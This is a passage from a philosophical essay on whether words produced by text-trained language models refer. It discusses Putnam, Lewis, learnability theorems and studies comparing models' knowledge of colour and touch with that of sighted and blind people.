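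One could reject Putnam's verdict and say that, before chemistry, "water" on both planets applied to any liquid that looked and behaved in a certain way. The word would then have had the same reference on both planets, so the story would not be an example of one role with two references. This would not affect the permutation argument, because that argument doesn't depend on judgements about such cases.

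### What could rule out the shuffles?

Lewis thinks we know that "cat" refers to cats, so something besides the truth of what people say must constrain reference. He proposes that some things and classes are more natural than others, which makes them more eligible as referents. A word can refer to the combination of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but that combination is a poor candidate. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things. On this view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making people's statements true and giving their words natural referents. People can then be wrong about the world, because a natural interpretation may make some of their beliefs false.

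Naturalness can count against a shuffle as a whole even when some of the new references look reasonable on their own. In the example with three animals, it isn't unnatural for "is a dog" to apply to a cat, but "chases" now relates Tom to Polly and Polly to Rex. Polly has never chased Rex, and it is hard to think of a natural relation that covers just those two pairs.

Lewis admits that some indeterminacy would remain. Quine's alternatives to rabbits, such as parts still attached to a rabbit, are hardly less natural than rabbits. Naturalness also doesn't determine whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. Lewis would allow speakers to rely on descriptions such as "the liquid that is abundant on this planet", but "this planet" refers to different planets on Earth and Twin Earth, even though the words are the same in both places.

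Most philosophers would first appeal to causes to settle what a word refers to. If there are as many cherries as cats, some permutation will swap them, but cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answers that this is "just more theory". "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is another sentence, and we can reinterpret "cause" as well, so that the sentence comes out true when "cats" refers to cherries. If this answer works, the permutation argument threatens Fodor's atomism as much as holism, because any theory of reference is stated in words.

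Lewis replies that Putnam has confused a constraint with a description of it. A causal theorist requires that cats really do cause the use of "cat", whatever anyone says about it, and not that the sentence about causes come out true on some interpretation. Button and Walsh agree that if causation does fix reference, reinterpreting "causation" is misinterpreting it. Lewis grants that the causal theorist can't win the debate, since the sceptic can always challenge the words of the latest answer, but the theory could still be true.

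This seems right, and it helps atomists more than holists. A causal link with cats distinguishes them from cherries whether or not anyone describes the link. Relations between words can't do this, because they are the same under both interpretations. A holist who wants word relations to help fix reference has to add something, such as Lewis's natural classes or causal links with the world. The addition might be modest, since on Lewis's view the classes already exist in nature, and relations between words could then largely settle which class each word refers to.

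### What an ideal learner could work out

Text sometimes states that two expressions stand for the same thing. For example, programmers write tests asserting that a variable equals 3, and an English speaker might say "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could recover from such assertions.

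In one formal argument, an imaginary learner has more help than any corpus could provide. It can choose any two expressions and any context, and an oracle answers whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds with a class of languages if a single procedure always gives the right result for every language in the class.

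Their first theorem is that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as in arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the number of the first string that the oracle counts as equal to it. "2+2", "3+1" and "4" all receive the number that belongs to "4". The search always ends because every expression is equal to itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same number.

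The learner has sorted expressions into groups with equal values. If we shuffled the values, for example by swapping 4 and 7, the oracle's answers would stay the same, and so would the learner's representations. The theorem is therefore compatible with Putnam's argument. Merrill and colleagues count a system as understanding a language if its representations preserve relations such as equality. They accept that if meaning is reference to things in the world, a system without grounding can't understand it.

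The theorem extends from equality to any other relation of meaning, including entailment, for the same kind of language. The learner then stores the oracle's answers in a table that grows exponentially with the length of the expression. This oracle gives entailments directly, while the later experiments showed that they can be recovered only imperfectly from real models' probabilities.

The negative theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with context, like that of a variable in a program or a pronoun in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages based on Python. Each language has a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know its value. Each program checks whether some number *n* is less than M. The learner has to represent this check and the expression "True" so that the second program can decide, for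 every *n*, whether they have the same value.

Suppose M is infinite, and the learner asks about *n* = 5, 50 and 500. The oracle answers yes each time, as it would if M were 501, so the learner must build the same representations in both cases. But for *n* = 600, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 501, so the second program will be wrong about one of the two languages. The same problem arises at larger values of *n* for any finite number of questions.

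This proof depends on requiring the learner to make no errors over an infinite range of *n*. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. A learner who already knows M has no difficulty. Someone who could run the programs, rather than only read them, would face the same obstacle. Each run would show whether the check was true for one value of *n*, which is exactly what the oracle reveals, so finitely many runs would not be enough. The theorem is therefore about the limits of learning from examples at least as much as about the lack of grounding.

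Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code, but they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. In their main model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in English the reference of "that" can depend on what is in the room.

In an appendix, they allow for authors who are uncertain or disagree. For a single author, they consider whether a sentence is true in every situation that the author thinks possible. They state that two sentences agree in this respect exactly when their truth values match in each situation. This isn't quite right, because one sentence can be true only in the first of two situations and the other only in the second. Neither is then true in both situations, so the sentences agree in this respect, although their truth values differ in each situation. A learner could avoid the problem by comparing every sentence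 with one that it knows to be true in all situations, such as "Zero equals zero".

Text that pools many authors is harder to learn from. Suppose the oracle answers yes if at least one author gives two sentences the same truth value. It then answers yes when two authors both reject both sentences. It also answers yes when both reject the first sentence but only one rejects the second, even though the other author now accepts the second. Asking more questions about these two sentences would not distinguish the two cases. Real text gives more information than this oracle, because it also shows how often people say each thing.

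## Comparing models with people: what text reveals about colour, touch and use

Merrill and colleagues studied what an ideal learner could work out from text. Psychologists have asked how much of people's knowledge about colours, smells or pillows a real model can recover from the text people actually write.

### Synonyms and sweaters

In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais applied latent semantic analysis, a method for searching documents, to the meanings of words. Their program counted how often each word occurred in each article of an encyclopedia and compressed the table of counts with singular value decomposition. They tested it on synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. Each question gives a word and four possible synonyms, and the program chose the one whose vector had the highest cosine with the word's. It got 64.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing.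 *Distributional Semantics: Meaning Through Culture and Interaction* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) describes this score as on a par with non-native applicants to English-speaking universities.

The score was highest at around 300 dimensions and far lower with two or three, or with no compression. This is probably because writers often choose one word for a thing and keep to it, so two synonyms may seldom occur in the same article and their rows in the full table have little in common. Compression merges articles with similar vocabularies, which makes the synonyms' rows more alike, but too much compression merges nearly everything. So there can be a good reason to prefer a particular number of dimensions, but here it came from the exam's answer key, which English speakers had written, and not from the encyclopedia.

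Three years later, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson challenged such models with stories about unusual uses of ordinary objects. In one story, a woman on a camping trip has forgotten her pillow, so she fills an old sweater with leaves. In another version, she fills it with water. People found the leaves sensible and the water absurd, though few of them can have read about either. Latent semantic analysis hardly distinguished the two versions, since "leaves" and "water" are about equally likely to appear in a story about camping. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences by working out what a body could do with the objects, and that word statistics don't contain this knowledge.

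The test also put the program at a disadvantage because latent semantic analysis represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, so it can't represent which thing goes into which. It may have failed because it couldn't combine words properly, rather than because it lacked information about sweaters. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer models, only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference between possible and impossible uses, and it accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgements. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on text, so text does contain some of the knowledge that Glenberg and Robertson thought it lacked.

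Defenders of distributional models also replied that language already reflects bodily experience. *Images of the unseen* cites studies by the psychologist Max Louwerse and colleagues that found perceptual information in patterns of word use. It also describes work that used word2vec vectors to extract a dimension that tracks how concrete people judge words to be. But the information may be rough. Louwerse and Connell used word co-occurrence to predict which perceptual sense a word is most related to, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes the predictions as coarse.

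### The layout of colour

Colour allows a more exact test because the CIELAB colour space gives each colour three coordinates, for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Its designers chose these coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. A distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared this map with text-only models' vectors for 18 one-word colour terms. They correlated the two sets of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with their networks, and also looked for a linear mapping from one space to the other. They found a significant correspondence with both methods. It was closer for warm colours than for cool ones, and it varied partly with how people use the terms, such as how often a term occurs in set phrases.

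Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model that had learned where a few words belonged in a small "world" could work out where others belonged. For directions, the world was a grid of zeros with a single 1 in it. After examples of "north" and "east", for example, the model had to label grids that showed south or west. For colours, the world was the set of codes computers use for mixing red, green and blue light, in which (255, 0, 0) is red. The examples included the main colours and shades of red, and the test included shades such as navy blue.

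Web pages are full of colour codes, so a model might simply have memorized them. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds, where every word moved but the relations between the words stayed the same, and in random worlds, where they shuffled the words. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words that were not in the examples:

| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing a word of the right kind |
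|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

These scores are modest, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When GPT-3 had three tries, its accuracy in the true world rose to 64% for the spatial words and 60% for compass directions, but only 34% for colours. The smaller GPT-2 models did little better than chance on directions.

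GPT-3 learned a false compass about as easily as the true one. It had learned the relations between the directions in training, and the examples fixed which way was north. The inverted colours in the philosophers' story would presumably have been no harder for it to learn. Goldstone and Rogosky's program behaved the same way when given one correct pair as a hint, which fits the view that relations determine much of the matching once something else has fixed a few points. But the worlds here were also strings of characters, and a colour code is connected with red light only because people build screens that turn the code into light.

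Later models can reproduce more of the structure of perception. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Marjieh and colleagues, who asked language models to rate how similar pairs of items were in six perceptual domains. The ratings recovered the colour wheel and the pitch helix, a coil in which notes rise steadily but those an octave apart lie close together because they sound alike.

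The results are less impressive for the vectors inside a model. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models descriptions of colours in up to ten languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". At each layer, they measured how well the similarities among the descriptions matched those among the colours in the CIELAB colour space, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores mostly stayed between 0 and 0.2, peaking in the early layers and then falling by about 80% before the output. English descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached much higher peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", never exceeded 0.10.

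Descriptions of the same colours in different languages matched each other much better, with average scores of 0.56 to 0.71 at the start of the network and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a geometry of how people talk about colour, which is partly shared across those languages, rather than the geometry of how colours look. If they are right, agreement between two systems isn't evidence that either represents the world correctly, and this is a problem for Huh and colleagues' idea that models converge on reality.

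Vectors with a low score can still contain information about colour. Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the vectors, and one of them told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Overall similarity depends on everything in a vector, which may include a description's length, grammar and tone, whereas a classifier can pick out the few directions that matter for colour. The result is more awkward for the differential view, because distances alone capture the resemblances between colours rather poorly, and most of the information about warm and cool lies in directions that barely affect those distances.

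Models that have learned from images can do better, but they can't show what text alone provides. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares sixteen networks with people's judgements of colour similarity. CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions, seemed to come closest in fine detail. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between people's ratings of how strongly concepts go with 71 colours and the ratings given by GPT-4, whose training also included images.

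### People born blind

People blind from birth also have to learn about colour and light from others. Unlike a language model, they have hands, ears and people to question, but what they know sets a rough lower limit on what someone can learn without sight. Blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind people don't seem to treat such words as merely abstract. Their brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", and differently again to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

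In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people on what animals look like. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour. Remembered descriptions don't easily explain this result, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny proposed that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Their mistakes fit this explanation. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal might give it a mammal's skin and a bird's shape.

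Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that blind people might not need to infer so much, because patterns of word use contain a good deal of information about how animals look. They found that similarities between word vectors were related to people's judgements of appearance. Kim and colleagues answered that both people and models need inference to learn appearance from language.

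The two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that puts "bat" near other mammals will tend to get its fur right whether or not anyone has written about the fur. The colour result doesn't show which is right. Kim, Elli and Bedny measured how easily sighted people describe an animal's colour when asked, but people have little reason to mention what everyone can see. A writer is more likely to mention that an elephant is white than that it is grey. So colour could be hard to learn from what people say even if it is easy to describe.

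More recent studies also find the largest differences for animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places such as "swamp" and "bay", and differed most for birds. This may be because sighted city-dwellers compare animals largely by their looks. People who know animals well rely more on behaviour and habitat, so a sighted ornithologist might also disagree with most other sighted people about crows and doves. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did. They also gestured less often for animals and for objects that people can't handle, but not for objects that people can handle. Even for those objects, sighted people often made several gestures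 for one word, while blind people typically made one.

*Embodied language of emotions* compares blind and sighted people directly with a distributional model. Participants judged how strongly different emotions go with different parts of the body, and the researchers calculated the same associations from the vectors of an Italian model. The model's figures correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people born blind and at 0.29 with those of sighted people, which suggests that blind people rely somewhat more on what they hear others say. But the groups' answers correlated with each other at above 0.79. Word statistics, at least as this model captured them, therefore explain only a small part of what blind and sighted people have in common here. Much of the rest is probably explained by the fact that both have bodies in which they feel fear and anger.

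### Smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models with people in this area. It used two existing sets of human ratings, covering about 4,400 English words. For one set, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete they were. For the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experienced what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of what goes on inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images.

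Because people differ among themselves, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings were any less like an individual person's than another person's were. For each kind of quality, the table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that they were:

| | Qualities | Comparisons across the four models | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | 7 | 28 | 16 |
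| Senses | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Movements | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes in the last two rows. Xu and colleagues also compared the whole arrangement of words, using distances between their ratings. This shows that pasta is more like noodles than roses, even if all three have a strong smell. Agreement with people was again lower for the senses and for movement. But the paper's title fits the Google models better than the OpenAI ones. Agreement about the senses was lower by about two and a half standard deviations for PaLM and Gemini, but by only 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 taken together, whose large drop was for movement.

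Xu and colleagues think training on images helped. The more closely people's ratings of a quality were associated with their ratings of sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model for outsiders to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text, so it seems a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

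The rating task limits what the results can mean. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the others how much "you" experience something by smelling it, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. A well-read person with no sense of smell could answer that question. The wording also affects human ratings. Deaf people in one study rated words as having less to do with hearing than hearing people did, whereas blind and sighted people in *Haptic Compensation* gave similar ratings for vision. The researchers point out that the study of deaf people asked what "you" experience, while theirs asked about "people". The words to be rated also usually appear alone, so a person may rate the "bark" of a dog and a model the "bark" of a tree. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* instead provides ratings for ambiguous words in context.

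A model's ratings may also understate what it has learned. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) started from GPT-4o-mini, whose arrangement of words by sense and movement had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's. Its ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's, at −0.08, although the model accepts images. After further training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, the overall correlation rose to 0.72 on the evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58. Those ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

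People's ratings of one set of words contain little direct information about a word outside that set, so the model probably already had much of what it needed, and the training taught it to express that on the rating scale. This is a reason not to treat its scores before this training as a measure of what text lacks. The improved scores can't be credited to text alone, though, because the corrections came from people who can smell and touch things. Training on the same kind of information as questions and answers barely improved the ratings, which again suggests that the form of the task matters a great deal.

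Newer models show the same gap between what they can rate and what they mention unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly on abstract words such as "justice". In two experiments, models gave open-ended responses to a word, and the researchers sorted these into types, such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and mere verbal association. In a third, models rated nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time.

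| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing five properties for each of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing properties, the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were reliably closer to people on the ratings, but not on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Gemma models that tracked sensorimotor, social and other dimensions, and steering a model along one of these dimensions made it list more properties of that type. So the models can represent these aspects of a word, but they differ from people in when they mention them.

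Models may list more verbal associations than people do because the words mean something different to them, as *The Grounding Gap* suggests. The difference could also come from habits of answering. People asked about "justice" may recall a quarrel, while chatbots have learned to give the kind of answer their users find helpful, which might explain why the models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Lexicographers would probably also list more verbal associations than most people do, even though they know what "justice" means.

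### Who wrote the text

Where models succeed on colour or touch, the relations between words must carry the information. This is consistent with the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis, since the people who wrote the text could see, and they compared, sorted and described things partly by how they looked. In *Distributional Learning of Appearance*, Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) developed this idea into the hypothesis that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts.

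Perception explains the patterns in how people write about colour, and those patterns explain the model's vectors. If human eyes responded to different wavelengths, people would group colours differently, and the vectors for "red" and "orange" would change as a result. Similarly, one could reconstruct much of a city's street plan from a few million taxi receipts, but the receipts don't determine where the streets are. Recovering the colour wheel from text is therefore no evidence that the relations between colour words make them mean what they do.

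It isn't evidence against that claim either. A holist can agree that perception caused the pattern and still hold that a word's meaning is its place in the pattern. Testing this would require words whose relations stayed the same while their connection with perception changed, and ordinary text doesn't provide any. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' work, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far anyone can separate sensory experience from language if language already contains so much of it.

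Arguing against holism from the models' failures is as hard as arguing for it from their successes. Suppose a model contains no information about how much people use their hands when they deal with a "hammer". Then it lacks some of what people know about hammers, and the word's role in the model is poorer than its role for people. This leaves open whether the model's word refers to hammers. Someone born blind who is wrong about the colour of flamingos must still be referring to flamingos, or the mistake would not be about them. Knowing how a thing looks or feels belongs to sensorimotor grounding, and reference may depend on something else.

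*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes that if researchers can measure no difference between the representations of a text-only model and those of a model with senses, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the questions at hand. That is a reasonable way to judge which model better explains how people behave, but it can't be the test for reference. On Putnam's view, a speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth could match on every such measurement and still be talking about different liquids.

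Models without bodies capture a great deal about meaning, even though bodily experience seems essential to how people understand words and the models don't adequately explain how a word comes to refer to anything. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call this the "distributional paradox". They argue that it arises from confusing a model of what words mean with a model of the concepts in people's heads.

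Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reject Fodor's picture, in which learning a word means attaching it to a concept one already has, because it would require a stock of innate concepts. They prefer the view that a word is a cue that calls up whatever a person associates with it, including sights, textures and other words. But these associations vary too much from person to person to be what people share when they understand each other. They argue that people instead share a public pattern of use, which is the word's meaning. A distributional model describes this pattern without describing anyone who uses it, much as a theory of aerodynamics describes the flow of air without explaining how engineers design an aircraft. Languages have also adapted over many generations to the people who speak them, so the pattern is partly "grounded by proxy".

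This explains the evidence fairly well. Models should do best on what people often put into words, and worse on things people mostly learn by doing, such as how to move one's hands. Glenberg and Robertson's sweater example also stops being a counterexample, because working out what to do with leaves is a task for someone who uses the language, not part of the language. The view also gives the holist a version of the reply to the instability objection that doesn't depend on Ann and Ben having similar minds, since it doesn't place meaning in their minds.

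The weak point is the move from patterns of use to patterns in text. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen adopt the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that referring is something people do with an expression, and that its meaning consists of general directions for doing it. Directions for using "cat" to refer to cats must include some information about which animals to use it for. A corpus contains the words people used but not most of what was in front of them at the time, though Firth had wanted to include those surroundings. In Contreras Kallens and Christiansen's version of Harnad's merry-go-round, someone who knows only the neighbours of "cat" still can't pick out a cat.

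## Theories of reference applied to systems trained on text

Someone who knows only the neighbours of "cat" is in much the same position as the octopus in a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they write about, but it is very good at finding patterns and in time can predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

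The octopus handles small talk well, and when the islander sends plans for a catapult that throws coconuts, it replies with the kind of praise it has seen before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" stands for.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can intend to communicate with it. These intentions are usually about things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window." Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from text alone can't learn meaning.

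The bear example matters less to Bender and Koller's argument than it seems to. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from far more text than two people's messages. Bender and Koller could answer that a chatbot can give the right advice without knowing what a bear is. But then their argument depends on their definition of meaning rather than on the octopus's failure to give useful advice. If every meaning includes an intention about something outside the text, it follows almost immediately that text alone doesn't contain meanings.

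### Conceptual role without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition in 2022. They defended conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning comes from the role its concept plays in a person's thinking. Language models learn a lot about how words relate to one another, so on this view they probably capture much of what words mean, whether or not the words refer to anything.

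Conceptual role semantics works best for words like "and", which don't stand for things. Someone who accepts "A and B" may infer A and may infer B, and someone who accepts both A and B may infer "A and B". Many of the theory's defenders think that following these rules is all it takes to mean *and*. On that view, a language model that follows them would mean the same by "and" as people do.

"Coconut" is a harder case. A model can learn that coconuts grow on palms, float and contain a sweet liquid, but Putnam showed that such relations would stay the same if the words' references were shuffled so that each word stood for something else. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they claim that role is a large part of meaning, not that it settles reference. Their claim is compatible with the octopus not knowing which things are coconuts.

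### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither. Their conclusion is more extreme than Bender and Koller's.

Their main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. But what she said seems false, so her intention must determine which kind of bat her word refers to. Intentions also determine which language someone is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English.

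Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker needs some attitude, conscious or not, that connects the string with the conventions of one of them. For example, Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sports equipment, and her word "bat" refers to the mammal because the first concept led her to say it.

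They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack such attitudes. One is that a model represents "bat" with the same vector in both senses. Another is that a transformer works on numbers that could just as well encode amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, so nothing about the numbers identifies them as language. A third is that training rewards the model only for predicting the next piece of text. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on memories of trains and stations, whereas a model has stored only which strings tend to follow which others.

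The point about "bat" is true only of the standing vector. Self-attention gives the word one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. Researchers can also change what a model writes by changing a state inside it, as they did with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. So if an implicit intention is an inner state that explains why someone used a word, a transformer has states of roughly the right kind. The point about the fish isn't decisive either, since a neuron in Sita's brain has no label showing whether its signals began in her eyes or her ears.

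Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations. If so, two vectors for "bat" are not by themselves two concepts, because nothing makes either of them about mammals. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on intentions. If some state inside the model were about flying mammals, the model could have the implicit intention they require. So whether it has that intention depends on whether its states refer to anything, which is again the grounding problem.

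Hattangadi and Schoubye use a similar argument against Piantadosi and Hill. Suppose that conceptual role semantics is right about "and", and that a model follows the rules for the word perfectly. An electronic AND gate also has the right pattern, since its output is on only when both of its inputs are on, but it is just switching voltages. The rules for "and" describe a meaning only if the sentences it joins stand for claims that can be true or false, and Hattangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's sentences make no claims.

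The gate's output is on only when both inputs are on. It computes *and* if "on" stands for true, but *or* if "on" stands for false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. So the gate's behaviour doesn't determine which of the two it computes. The rules for "and" do distinguish it from "or", because they have a direction. They allow a step from "A and B" to A, while the rules for "or" don't allow a step from "A or B" to A. But a rule for moving from one string to another could also belong to a game. This objection works if the strings really are meaningless, so it adds little to the argument that they are.

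According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, people can learn a lot from the outputs even if they are meaningless, because readers supply the meaning. Readers might do the same if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal", readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. Hattangadi and Schoubye call meaning supplied this way "ersatz meaning".

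### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also discuss the ants, but compare them with a student called Luke. Luke first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a single sentence, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

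Luke's word refers to Peano because he read it in a text whose author got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Ants that traced the same letters would have no such connection with Peano. This account is externalist, meaning that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam gives a similar example. Many people can't tell elms from beeches, but when they call an elm a beech they are mistaken, because their word "beech" refers to the trees experts call beeches.

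A language model could learn from the same sentence as Luke and produce the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's isolation from Peano is no reason to deny that its word refers to him, since Luke is nearly as isolated. The model learned from words that people had used to refer, not just from shapes. On their view, whether its word refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They think its fluent conversation is some reason to say that it does, but don't claim to have proved it.

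If they are right, the octopus is a poor test of reference. Most people who can't pick out a beech can still talk about beeches, and the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, whether a system can learn from text what its words refer to. The answer could be no even if the words do refer, just as Luke can refer to Peano without having learned which man he was.

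Luke does have an advantage over the model, because he can intend to talk about the man the article was about. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of chains of communication, thought that such an intention was necessary. If someone hears of Napoleon and names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", the name doesn't refer to the emperor when they use it for the aardvark. Hattangadi and Schoubye use this point against Mandelkern and Linzen, arguing that a speaker borrows a reference only by intending to defer to other people.

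### Can design replace intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. Koch gives the example of Martha, who has lived for years in an isolated community. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. This claim is false and is all she has heard about him, but she can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive.

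Koch separates the moment when Martha picks up the name from her later uses of it. People usually say a name without thinking about using it as others do, so her later uses require only that she doesn't decide to use it differently. A model meets this condition because it can't decide anything. When Martha first picks up the name, however, something must ensure that she goes on using it for the same person. In her case, this is her intention to use it as the conspiracy theorist did. Koch argues that a language model's design has the same effect, because engineers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from.

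Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words as people do. Models learn words by adjusting vectors to fit statistics, and nobody has shown that people learn them that way. Models also do different things with words. The person who wrote "That ball is red" may have been looking at a beach ball, and other writers were apologizing or giving warnings. A model that can't see or apologize isn't using the words in just the same way.

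Green also thinks that Koch's requirement for later uses of a name is too weak. Suppose someone has used the name "Obama" several times and then says she did not intend to refer to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she was talking about the former president, even though she never decided to use the name differently. Green suggests that speakers need a positive intention, which can be implicit.

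The objection about design is right about Koch's wording but doesn't weaken the argument much, because Koch only needs the model's words to keep their reference, not to serve all the same purposes. A person born blind can refer to the colour red without using the word exactly as a sighted person does. Green allows that a weaker claim, such as "largely the same way", might be enough for Koch.

The bigger difficulty is that training preserves patterns of words, and a model can continue a pattern when there is nothing to refer to. A chatbot asked for an expert on medieval bridges may invent a "Dr Helga Brandvold" with a university and a list of books. The name fits the patterns in the training text as well as a real scholar's would, but it belongs to nobody. Koch can say that no chain of communication leads from this name to a person. That seems right, but then continuing the pattern isn't enough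 for reference, because the name must also come from people who used it for someone.

### Saying words without knowing what they mean

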